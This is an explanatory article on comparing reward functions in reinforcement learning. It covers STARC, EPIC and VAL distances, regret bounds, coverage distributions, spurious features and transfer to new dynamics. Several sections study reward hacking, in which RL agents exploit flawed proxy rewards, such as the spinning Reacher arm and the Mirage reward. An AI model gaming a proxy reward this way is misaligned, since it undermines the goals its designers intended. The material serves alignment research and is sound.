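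The policy must be the same for both rewards, but it does not have to be good, as Joar Skalse writes in a 2025 summary of *STARC*. Skalse and colleagues used a policy that picks every action with equal probability. They also describe a minimal canonicalisation, which chooses the smallest of all equivalent rewards. For the L2 norm, this smallest reward is unique and gives tighter regret bounds, but finding it required too much computation for their experiments.

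### Three states with and without A

In the earlier example, the true rewards for entering A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. Suppose that each action takes the agent to a state of its choice, and let π choose at random. Under both rewards π earns 1 per step on average, so with γ = 0.9 its value is 10 in every state. The advantage of moving to a state is the reward for entering it, plus 0.9 × 10, minus 10. This gives 1, 0 and −1 under the true reward and 1, −1 and 0 under the learned one. After dividing each set of advantages by its L2 norm, the distance between them is 1.

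Removing A leaves B and C, with true rewards of 1 and 0 and learned rewards of 0 and 1. Any change to π that increases return under one reward decreases it by the same amount under the other, so the distance is 2, the maximum.

| | STARC distance (maximum 2) | EPIC distance over all three states (maximum 1) | Share of the range lost by an optimal policy for the learned reward | Largest share lost by any replacement the learned reward allows |
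|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reachable | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3/4 |
| A out of reach | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns show why the STARC distance is not zero while A is reachable, even though the optimal policies agree. Under the learned reward, a policy that goes to A half the time and to B half the time has a return of 10, and so does a policy that always goes to C. Somebody relying on the learned reward would therefore accept a switch from the first policy to the second, but the true return would fall from 15 to 0, out of a range of 20. STARC covers such switches between imperfect policies as well as the choice of an optimal one.

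EPIC would also give its maximum distance if the evaluator restricted it to B and C. STARC does better in this example only because its calculation uses information about which states the agent can still reach.

The distance also depends on the policy π. If π always goes to A, the advantages are 0, −1 and −2 under the true reward and 0, −2 and −1 under the learned one. The distance with A reachable is then 0.63 instead of 1. VAL distances computed with different policies are therefore not comparable.

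### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Skalse and colleagues explain the distance geometrically. A policy's occupancy measure lists the expected number of times the policy makes each transition, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its transition's reward. Each policy is thus a point in space, and a reward function gives every point a height, the expected return, so that the heights form a tilted plane.

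The points for all policies form a polytope whose shape depends on T, the starting states and γ, but not on the reward. Only the component of a reward parallel to this polytope can make one policy better than another. Shaping and S'-redistribution change the perpendicular component, which canonicalisation discards.

In the three-state example, each reward depends only on the state entered, so a triangle is enough to show the policies. Its corners stand for always going to A, always going to B and always going to C, and mixtures lie in between. The true and learned rewards increase in directions 60 degrees apart. Removing A leaves only the edge between B and C, along which the two rewards increase in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart. The L2 distance is twice the sine of half the angle, so it is 1 before A is removed and 2 after. Other STARC distances give different values, but each stays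 within constant factors of the angle between the two rewards along the solid.

This picture also shows how far one can trust a learned reward that is known to be close to the true one. If the angle between the two is at most θ, any policy change whose direction is less than 90° − θ from the learned reward's direction also raises the true return. When θ is 60°, this guarantee covers only changes less than 30° from the learned reward's direction.

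### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Every STARC distance is sound and complete (Theorems 1 and 2), so it bounds the worst-case relative loss in its environment from above and below.

The proof of soundness follows the proof of EPIC's regret bound until the end, where it converts the loss back to the original scale by multiplying it by the size of the canonical reward. Unlike EPIC, STARC removes the parts of the reward that no policy can affect, so if all policies have the same return, the canonical reward is zero everywhere. The range of returns is therefore a norm on canonical rewards. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other, so the size of the canonical reward is at most a constant times the range of returns.

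The VAL distance between the opposite rewards in each earlier pair is always 2, although their EPIC distance can be almost zero. This holds for the row of three states, however large the value M that both rewards have on the impossible jumps, and for the delivery robot with the bonus for sunny weather.

To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues start from the fact that the solid of policies contains a small ball of the same dimension as the solid. They choose two policies at opposite ends of a diameter of this ball that have equal value under the learned reward and differ as much as possible under the true reward. This difference grows with the angle between the rewards, which gives the lower bound.

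The uniqueness result follows because every sound and complete distance lies between constant multiples of the same worst-case loss, so any two such distances lie between constant multiples of each other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no distance can improve substantially on STARC, and they call their work "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to compare rewards. Skalse is more careful in a 2025 summary, adding that STARC captures similarity for "one informative way" of defining it.

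The constants leave more room for improvement than this conclusion suggests. Suppose an agent spends nearly all its time in a main room and lands in an attic about once in 10,000 steps, whatever it does. In each place it chooses between two levers, one with a positive reward and one with a negative reward. The true rewards are 0.01 and −0.01 in the main room and 1 and −1 in the attic. The learned reward is correct in the attic but swaps the two rewards in the main room. With a random policy π, the VAL distance with L2 norms is only 0.02, because the attic's large rewards dominate the comparison. But an agent optimising the learned reward pulls the wrong lever nearly every time and loses about 99% of the range between the worst and best possible returns.

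Weighting each state in the norm by how often the random policy visits it raises the distance from 0.02 to about 1.41. Both versions are STARC distances and are equivalent under the uniqueness theorem, but an evaluator would approve the reward at 0.02 and not at 1.41.

### Whose dynamics to use

STARC's guarantees hold for one T, and a distance of zero under the old T is little evidence of a small distance under a new one. In the row of three states, the learned reward described earlier is wrong only on the impossible jumps between A and C, where it is too high by 2. Its VAL distance to the true reward is 0. If a passage opens between A and C, an agent trained on this reward loses nearly all its return, and the VAL distance rises to 0.82.

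Skalse and colleagues reply that an evaluator can use the T of the environment where the agent will work. They add that VAL needs only samples from T, which they say are always available in reinforcement learning. They conclude that the dependence on T is not a meaningful limitation.

Computing the distance for one environment works well when the new environment is already available for experiments. A company that moves a robot from one warehouse to another may have a simulator of the second, and a benchmark designer has access to every environment in the benchmark. If there are several candidates, the evaluator can compute the distance for each and take the largest. This maximum is still a pseudometric, and it bounds the loss in every candidate environment.

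The reply is weaker when the change has not happened yet, because nobody can sample the dynamics of a road after next winter's frost, or of a market after competitors have responded to the agent. Even when the environment exists, sampling it means acting in it. Nyanhongo and colleagues warn that learning a policy can be unsafe in healthcare or autonomous driving, and trying random actions to estimate VAL would be no safer. An evaluator also cannot start a physical system from any state they like. Skalse and colleagues drew states and actions at random in their robot arm test, but the arm was simulated, and the simulator supplied the next state.

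An evaluator who has access to the new environment can also retrain there. Compared with retraining, STARC avoids optimising a policy and gives information about all policies instead of one. But it requires access to the new environment, which EPIC was designed to avoid.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest computing V^π in a different environment where it is easier to compute. This fails for rewards that differ by S'-redistribution, because the value function and the average over next states must be computed with the same T. In the row of three states, suppose the evaluator takes the values from the version with the passage. They are 0 everywhere for the true reward, but 4.67, 4 and 4.67 for the learned reward, because π now uses the jumps on which the learned reward is too high. The canonical value of staying in A is then 1 for the true reward and 0.53 for the learned one, although the two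 rewards agree on every possible move in the row.

### Variants without dynamics

An appendix to *STARC* defines "EPIC-like" distances for evaluators who have no T. These follow the same three steps, but the canonicalisation removes only potential shaping. EPIC is one of these distances. Another canonicalises each reward to the smallest one that shaping can produce from it.

Skalse and colleagues prove their results about EPIC for the whole class of distances it belongs to. Every distance in the class has a regret bound like EPIC's that holds for all dynamics, but none is sound or complete. An evaluator therefore can't fix these flaws in EPIC by changing its norm or the way it removes shaping.

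A better distance for transfer might be zero exactly when two rewards order policies the same way under every T. Potential shaping and positive scaling do not account for all such pairs, and fully describing them was an open problem in early 2025.

### Correlation with regret in random environments

In 2023, Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures, including regret, in small random environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. Each measure combined a canonicalisation, a norm to divide by and a norm to measure distance. Transition probabilities were random but sparse, so an action could typically lead to about five of the 32 states. The researchers drew a random reward independently for each combination of state, action and next state, then rescaled, shifted, shaped or thinned out some of the rewards.

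Two random rewards in such a large space are nearly always close to uncorrelated. To get a spread of distances, the researchers moved from one reward to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. Using 16 pairs of rewards in each of 192 environments gave 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they found the optimal policy for each reward, measured how much return it lost under the other reward as a share of the range of possible returns, and averaged the two losses.

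The table gives the correlation between this regret and the distance for some of the combinations. "VALPotential" subtracts the same value function as VAL but does not average over next states. The weighted norm multiplies each transition's contribution by its probability under T.

| Canonicalisation | L2 in both steps | L1 in both steps | Weighted L1 in both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
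| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

VAL does clearly better than EPIC and DARD in their original form, which uses L2. With L2, VALPotential does no better than DARD, so VAL's lead comes from averaging over next states rather than from the value function. Weighting by T has a similar effect, because it ignores impossible transitions and gives less weight to unlikely ones. It raises EPIC's correlation to 0.830. VALPotential with ordinary L1 for the division and weighted L1 for the distance had the highest correlation, 0.876, although it is not a STARC distance.

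VAL is also the safest choice for an evaluator who is unsure which norms to use. Its correlation was at least 0.707 whichever norm was used for the division, whereas EPIC's fell to 0.052 with one combination of norms based on the largest absolute value. Leaving out the division gave worse results for every canonicalisation, and reduced VAL's correlation to between 0.14 and 0.17.

In a straight-line fit, EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and VAL for 73% with L2 or 76% with L1. This is a noticeable gain, although Nyanhongo and colleagues call VAL's improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal. However, the design favoured VAL because the rewards for different next states were independent random numbers, so much of the difference between two rewards was S'-redistribution, which VAL removes. Many practical rewards, such as the one in Point Maze, hardly depend on the next state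 once the state and action are given.

No STARC distance could have reached a correlation of 1, because the experiment measured regret only between optimal policies. Two rewards with the same optimal policy therefore have zero regret, but they may rank all other policies differently and so have a large STARC distance, as in the three-state example with A reachable. The experiment also computed every distance with the T of the environment in which it measured regret, so it shows what an evaluator gains by knowing the right dynamics but does not test how well the distances predict regret under new dynamics.

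### Reacher and the cost of value functions

Outside small environments, an evaluator has to estimate V^π. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with 11 continuous state dimensions and two action dimensions, which Wulfe and colleagues had also used. They trained a four-layer neural network to predict the returns of a random policy and estimated the norms from sampled transitions. The true reward was the negative distance to the target minus a penalty for large actions. They used L2 norms to compare this reward with four others.

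| Reward compared with the true reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| A second, less important target added | small | 1.26 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order but inaccurate. The shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward, so its distance should be 0, but the estimate is nearly half the maximum. On PointMass, EPIC distances between equivalent pairs were less than 0.001. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because they sum absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That does not explain the last row, where the estimate is too small. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both the overestimates and the underestimate, because they weaken any correlation, positive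 or negative, and so move every distance towards 1.41.

The value function is a likely source of such errors. EPIC cancels shaping arithmetically, using the same samples for both rewards, whereas VAL cancels it only as far as the network has learned the potential. At γ = 0.99, a state's value can be up to 100 times the reward of a single step, so a 1% error in the value can be as large as the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider the estimates good enough for ranking. But an evaluator with only one learned reward has nothing to rank, and could not tell from a distance of 0.9 whether that reward is equivalent to the true reward or seriously wrong.

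The study includes no policies trained in Reacher, so it does not relate these distances to lost return. The appendix also describes a reward that equals the true one on possible transitions and is random on all others. Results for this reward would have tested STARC's main advantage over EPIC in a continuous environment, but the paper does not report them.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that iteratively estimating the value function V^π can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison of rewards was supposed to avoid. They left STARC out of their experiments for this reason, so there is no published comparison of STARC with SRRD.

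The objection is partly right. Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding a good one, because the policy does not change during training and evaluation needs no exploration strategy. The same recorded trajectories can also be used for every reward. In a small environment, the values solve a system of linear equations, and most of the computation can be reused for each new reward. In a large environment, though, the evaluator has to train a new network for each reward and choose its learning rate, size and stopping point, the same settings that made retraining unreliable. Sparse rewards are again a problem. If a random policy almost never reaches the end of a long maze, its value is close to zero nearly everywhere, and the network's errors may be larger than the differences it has to measure.

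The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for offline evaluation on datasets with ground-truth rewards, because they don't require learning a policy. STARC distances avoid policy learning only if the dataset is sufficient to estimate both T and the value function of some fixed policy. A log from one environment might be sufficient for that environment, but it contains no samples of the dynamics after a change.

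## Coverage distributions and spurious features

EPIC requires transitions but not the dynamics T. The coverage distribution D and the states and actions used for canonicalisation usually come from policies run in one environment. If those policies never reached part of the environment, the distance contains no information about the rewards there.

### Three policies in Point Maze

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues measured how much the choice of D matters in Point Maze, where the agent steers a point mass around a wall to a goal. They collected transitions with three policies. The first moved at random and spread its transitions widely. The second was an expert that stayed near the direct path and the goal. The third switched between random and expert behaviour with 5% probability at each step.

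Gleave and colleagues compared four learned rewards with the ground truth. Regress was learned from reward values and Pref from comparisons, as in the DARD experiments. The other two come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate an expert while training a reward to distinguish the policy from the expert. One AIRL reward depends only on the state, the other on state and action. They also built a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to mislead. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the ground truth, multiplied by 1,000.

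| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth itself | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Regress | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Pref | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

Under EPIC, the four learned rewards keep the same order in every column, and none of their distances changes by a factor of two or more. NPEC and ERC are less stable. Under the random policy, the NPEC distance from the ground truth is 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for Pref, but under the expert it is only twice as large. The same ratio drops from 22 to 1.5 for ERC, and from 8.3 to 5.2 for EPIC.

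Part of NPEC's instability comes from its unreliable search rather than from D. Under the expert policy, its 95% interval for the second AIRL reward runs from 0.72 to 4.4, although the distance cannot exceed 1. ERC also ranks the four rewards in the same order under all three policies, so an evaluator who only wants a ranking would gain little from EPIC here. The test was also easy on Regress and Pref, because Gleave and colleagues drew their training data from the same kind of distribution as D.

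### The Mirage reward

The Mirage reward equals the ground truth everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. This state is far from the agent's start, on the other side of the wall. An agent that optimises Mirage has an incentive to go there instead of to the goal. Policies trained on Mirage had a return of about −30, compared with about −5 for policies trained on the ground truth.

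Under the expert's transitions, Mirage's distance from the ground truth is zero, up to sampling error. Under the random policy its distance is 0.017, less than half that of Regress, so an evaluator who chose the closest reward would have chosen Mirage. Mirage is far from the ground truth only under the mixture, where its distance is 0.397, because the expert's stretches take the agent around the wall and the random stretches then move it away from the goal.

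The confidence intervals give some warning under the random policy but none under the expert. Under the random policy, the interval for Mirage runs from 0.0035 to 0.035, while the intervals for the four learned rewards are all within 1% of the mean. The width of Mirage's interval suggests that the mirage state appeared often in some samples and hardly at all in others. Under the expert, the upper limit for Mirage is only 0.00009.

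A short calculation shows why rare visits hide large errors. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus a bonus b in a region that makes up a share p of D. Let the true reward have a standard deviation of σ and no correlation with the bonus. Leaving canonicalisation aside, the correlation between the two rewards is

ρ = σ / √(σ² + b²p(1 − p))

For a bonus ten times as large as σ, this gives:

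| Share of D in the region | Distance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 |

The regret is the same in every row because an agent that can reach the region will go there and stay. EPIC's regret bound remains valid, since its coverage factor K is at least 1/p for a policy that stays in the region. From row to row, K grows a hundredfold while the distance shrinks about tenfold, so the bound becomes looser.

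The same reasoning applies to training error. The average squared error of this learned reward is b²p, which approaches zero as p does. A network can therefore fit its training distribution almost perfectly and still cause the largest possible regret.

Retraining is better at finding this kind of error if the agent explores enough, because optimisation leads the agent towards any region where the learned reward is too high. Retraining misses errors such as the swapped order of B and C in the earlier example. The mixture policy caught Mirage, but Gleave and colleagues knew where the mirage was. Someone evaluating an unknown reward cannot tell whether the mixture has visited the regions where that reward is wrong.

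### Deliberately bad distributions

Gleave and colleagues also tried four distributions that a careful evaluator would avoid. "Shuffled" (their σ) draws states, actions and next states independently from the random policy's data. "Ind" draws every component of a state independently from a normal distribution, which produces physically impossible transitions. "Jail" confines the random policy to a square 0.09 wide, with the goal 0.5 away. The fourth distribution comes from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. The table again shows EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000.

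| Reward | Shuffled | Ind | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Pref | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The published distances show that EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changes under two of these distributions, although the paper's main text reports only one. Jail scrambles the order, and the wrong-corner policy swaps the two AIRL rewards, with intervals far too narrow for chance to explain the swap. NPEC's ranking also changes in two of the four cases, so by this count EPIC is no more robust than NPEC. ERC needs complete episodes, which only the last two distributions provide, and its ranking changes in both.

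In Jail, Regress looks like an unrelated reward and Mirage looks perfect, but policies trained on Regress perform better than those trained on Mirage. Regress probably scores badly because the true reward hardly varies inside such a small square, so the correlation mostly reflects the network's small errors. The same thing happened when DARD compared neighbouring transitions in this environment. Under Ind the order is right, but the ratio between the worst and best learned rewards is only 1.6, compared with 22 under the random policy, because the networks have to score states unlike anything in their training data.

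### Features that always occur together

Covering every place is not enough if two features of a state always occur together in the data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison that people judge, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward for picking up red boxes fits all the judgements. Redness is a spurious feature because it correlates with the true reward in the data but does not determine it.

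EPIC's canonicalisation does not separate the two features. It pairs states from different times, which creates transitions that never happened, but it does not change the states themselves, so it never produces a large blue box. DARD and SRRD have the same weakness when their states come from such data.

For example, let x be the size and z the redness of the box that the arm picks up, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward for entering the next state is x, and the learned reward is z. Both average zero and neither depends on the current state or the action, so canonicalisation does not change them. The EPIC distance is therefore the Pearson distance between x and z on D. If their correlation in the coverage data is 0.98, the distance is 0.10.

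If the robot moves to a warehouse where large boxes are mostly blue and the correlation is −0.5, the distance on warehouse transitions is 0.87, although neither reward function has changed. If the two features are jointly normal, boxes with a redness of 2 have an average size of 1.96 in the old data and −1 in the warehouse. A robot that seeks out red boxes therefore does worse than chance in the warehouse, despite doing almost perfectly in the old setting.

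Ind, one of the bad distributions in Point Maze, would have exposed this error. It draws each component of a state separately, so size and redness become uncorrelated and the distance rises to 0.71. But Ind also makes a sound network look worse, as it did with Regress.

A learned reward can also misuse the right quantity. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found an example in a simulated robot that feeds a patient, described in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Let x be the distance from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The true reward includes −|x|, but the learned reward behaved more like −x. Nearly all the training data came from in front of the face, where −|x| and −x are identical. The EPIC distance between these two terms would be 0 with data from that side only, but 0.71 if x were spread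 evenly over both sides. The robot trained on the learned reward moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

### EPIC distances before and after optimisation

Feeding was one of three main tasks in the 2022 study by Tien and colleagues, along with Reacher and a task in which a robot scratches a patient's itch. A program generated the preferences from the ground-truth reward, using trajectories from an expert that sometimes took random actions. The table gives the results for rewards learned from 52,326 comparisons.

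| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training could explain the failures, so Tien and colleagues scored both policies by the learned reward. In Reacher, the failed policy had a learned return of 45 and the successful one only 3, so the training algorithm had optimised the learned reward well and the reward was at fault. On the running robot HalfCheetah, the better policy also had the higher learned return (816 against 191), which points to a failure of training instead. This check is easy once both policies exist, and it resolves much of the uncertainty about false negatives in retraining.

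The failed Reacher policy folds the arm and spins it. High angular velocity was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the agent reached velocities far higher than any in that data.

Tien and colleagues computed EPIC distances separately on the data used to learn the reward and on the transitions agents made during policy training. They compared small and large networks, clean and noisy preferences, and rewards with and without access to all the relevant features.

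| Reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, clean preferences | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy preferences | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, all features | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Feeding, food not observable | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network and the noisy preferences appear to give better rewards on the reward-learning data but worse rewards on the policy-training data. Noise affected only about 3% of the labels, yet it led to far worse policies. The result for noise is only suggestive, because the gaps are about 0.03 and the averages cover only three seeds.

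In the last comparison, the distance on reward-learning data did predict the outcome. The robot succeeded in 4% of trials when the reward lacked information about the food, compared with 97% when the reward had all the features. This case probably differs from those with spurious features because a missing feature worsens the fit on the training data, whereas a spurious feature improves it.

No single distance threshold would have separated the rewards that produced good policies from those that produced poor ones. On policy-training data, the noisy reward had a distance of 0.164 but produced poor policies, while the reward with all features had a larger distance, 0.309, and produced a policy that almost always succeeded.

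To collect policy-training data, an evaluator must train a policy on the learned reward, and can then score that policy directly. EPIC then helps explain a failure but no longer predicts it before training. A benchmark could partly avoid this problem by pooling transitions from policies trained on many other rewards, although a new reward may have a flaw that none of those policies exploited.

Gathering preferences on the agent's own behaviour did not solve the problem either. Over 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old data, and trained both the reward and the policy further. The policy still performed poorly, even though test error remained very low.

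### How far an agent can move from the data

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A proxy is a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy had. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down under optimisation in this simulator and in simulations of pandemic control, blood glucose control and language model training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

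Their correlation r corresponds to ρ in the Pearson distance, with the base policy's data as D. They do not canonicalise the rewards first, so potential shaping can change r without changing the best policy.

They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and its logic shows what a given distance is worth. Subtract from each reward its mean under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the results X for the true reward and Y for the proxy. Then Y = rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with X on the base data. An agent that optimises Y may gain mostly through Z. How much it can gain that way depends on how far it moves from the base data, which the χ² divergence measures: the average, over the base data, of the squared relative change in how often each state-action pair occurs. This gives

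gain in X ≥ [gain in Y − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

Suppose r = 0.98, which corresponds to a distance of 0.10, and an agent raises Y by 2 standard deviations. If the agent spends all its time in a tenth of the base data, without changing the proportions within that tenth, χ² is 9 and the true reward rises by at least 1.43. If it spends all its time in a hundredth of the data, again without changing the proportions, χ² is 99 and the true reward rises by at least 0.02. There is no guarantee in states that the base policy never visits.

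Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise χ² during training, which keeps the agent near the data on which the correlation holds. The penalty addresses shifts that the agent causes, but new dynamics can raise χ² even if the policy stays the same, because the same actions now lead to different states.

### Test data that separate the features

An evaluator who suspects a spurious feature can build test data that breaks its correlation with the true reward. In 2026, Hwang and colleagues did this with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and they swapped the colours for the test. The table gives the accuracy of a standard preference network that learned each task separately.

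| Input | Task | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Pick up | 98% | 54% |
| State variables | Place | 100% | 83% |
| Images | Pick up | 83% | 17% |
| Images | Pull | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy of 5% means that the network ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, since guessing would give 50%. Increasing the number of comparisons of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task improved the standard method's accuracy only marginally, but more varied data helped more. When Hwang and colleagues trained one network on four tasks, two with large red cubes and two with large blue ones, its accuracy on swapped images of the pick-up task rose from 17% to 53%. When a written reason attached to each comparison ("the cube is larger") also guided the training, accuracy reached 96%. The preferences in this test were synthetic and all came with this one reason, so it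 is uncertain how well the method would work with reasons that people give. In the experiments with state variables, the rewards that did better on swapped colours also tended to produce more successful policies in the swapped environment.

Hwang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than reward distances, but an evaluator could add swapped scenes to D. A person can easily judge a large blue cube, unlike a teleporting robot, so a reference reward for such scenes is feasible.

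The swap requires someone to suspect colour first. Recent work on language models tries to find spurious features automatically. Here a reward model scores a written answer, and the spurious features include length and formatting. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a varied test set of human preferences, for simple cues that predict which answer people chose. An apologetic refusal predicted the choice without error in the safety questions, and length and headings were informative in other parts. The search examined the test data and not any particular reward model, but it means that a model relying on such cues could still score well. That may be one reason for the weak link between reward models' test scores and the performance of policies trained on them, a problem that *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports from several studies.

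*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the reward model instead. It generates possible explanations for the model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, discards those that fail a counterfactual check, and identifies six likely spurious preferences. Fine-tuning on data targeting these preferences improved three reward models on two tests of bias. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to name the qualities that should matter, so it doesn't need a list of spurious features. Its training data include pairs that differ in one of these qualities and pairs that differ only in other respects, which are treated as ties.

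An evaluator also has to choose how to combine ordinary and altered data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tests reward models at several levels of distribution shift and reports the worst accuracy along with an average measure of bias. This practice would also suit reward distances, because a single average can hide the informative cases. In the example with boxes, if a tenth of D comes from the warehouse and the rest from the old data, the correlation is 0.83 and the distance is 0.29. Computed separately, the distance is 0.10 on the old data and 0.87 on the warehouse data.

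## What training data leave undetermined when dynamics change

Varied test data can expose a spurious feature such as the colour of a box. But no matter how much data an engineer collects in one environment, many reward functions fit them equally well, and these can lead to different behaviour when the dynamics T change.

### Two rewards that look the same in training

Suppose an agent can wait, which leaves it where it is, or press a button, which leads to state X or state Y with probability one half each. The ground-truth reward gives 1 for either outcome of pressing, while a learned reward gives 2 for X and 0 for Y. Both give 0.5 for waiting. Pressing has an expected reward of 1 in both cases, so every policy has the same expected return under the two rewards. They differ only by S'-redistribution, and no record of an expert's choices can distinguish them.

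Suppose the mechanism wears out so that pressing always leads to Y. Pressing still earns 1 under the ground truth but 0 under the learned reward, so an agent trained on the learned reward waits forever. With γ = 0.9 its true return is 5, the lowest any policy can get, compared with 10 for pressing. If the worn mechanism always led to X instead, the agent would still press. It makes the wrong choice once the probability of Y exceeds three quarters.

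The table gives the distances between the two rewards. EPIC gives equal weight to both actions and both next states, and the STARC distance is the VAL version with L2 norms.

| Probability that pressing leads to Y | Regret | STARC distance (maximum 2) | EPIC distance (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (training) | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.58 |

STARC shows whether mistaking one reward for the other can do harm under the transition function T that the evaluator used. EPIC shows, without the new T, that the two rewards are not equivalent under all dynamics, but it does not show which change in T would be harmful.

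With full coverage, EPIC detects every such difference between rewards unless all policies in the environment have the same return. This is because S'-redistribution is never also potential shaping. For potential shaping to keep all expected rewards the same, the potential Φ of each state would have to equal γ times the average potential one step later, whatever the action. Since γ is below 1, only a potential of zero everywhere satisfies this, and it leaves the reward unchanged.

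In a fixed environment, only potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling preserve the order of all policies. Skalse and colleagues base STARC on this theorem (Proposition 1 in the STARC paper), which they take from Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike.

In a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, a reward function R(s, a, s') consists of 40,000 numbers. Averaging over next states leaves 400, one for each state-action pair, and removing the potential of each state leaves 300. These 300 numbers determine how the reward orders policies in that environment. The other 39,700 dimensions have no effect on behaviour unless the transition function T changes, so behaviour in that environment leaves them undetermined.

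### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

If an expert always takes the better action, an observer learns only that pressing the button earns at least 0.5 on average. The observer can learn more if the expert makes mistakes in a predictable way, as in the Boltzmann model, where the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their advantages. At β = 1 the expert presses about 62% of the time, and an observer who knows β can calculate from this that the advantages of pressing and waiting differ by exactly 0.5. But the expert's choices still depend only on the average reward for pressing, so the observer cannot tell how that reward is divided between X and Y.

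Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved the general version of this. A Boltzmann expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, as does the policy of an expert who maximises return plus an entropy bonus for varied behaviour, the model behind Maximum Entropy methods. An optimal policy is consistent with a larger set of rewards, because it does not show how much worse the other actions are.

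Comparisons can distinguish the two rewards in the example. At β = 1, a person comparing a step that ended in X with one that ended in Y picks X half the time if both outcomes are worth 1, but 88% of the time if X is worth 2 and Y is worth 0. Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited comparisons among all possible stretches of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible transition.

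This result holds only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. If people never made mistakes, their answers would give only a ranking. For example, comparisons of single steps would rank X above waiting and waiting above Y, whether X is worth 2 or 0.6. Pressing earns 1 on average in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so the best action differs even if T stays the same. Like demonstrations, comparisons also provide no information about transitions that cannot occur in training.

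Real people fit none of these models perfectly. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms assume people are indifferent to risk, although people often avoid it. Somebody who dislikes risk might wait rather than press a button that gives a reward of 2 or 0. An algorithm that assumes indifference to risk would infer that pressing gives an average reward of less than 0.5. If the dynamics then changed so that pressing always led to X, an agent trained on the inferred reward might pass up a guaranteed reward of 2. Skalse and Abate argue that better models of behaviour can reduce such errors but will never eliminate them.

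### A reward that the training data do not constrain

Skalse and colleagues (2022) also considered transferring a learned reward from training dynamics T₁ to new dynamics T₂. Their Theorem 4.2 states that, for any real-valued function L(s, a), some S'-redistribution of the true reward under T₁ has expected reward L(s, a) under T₂ at every state-action pair whose next-state probabilities have changed. Demonstrations from the training environment cannot rule this reward out.

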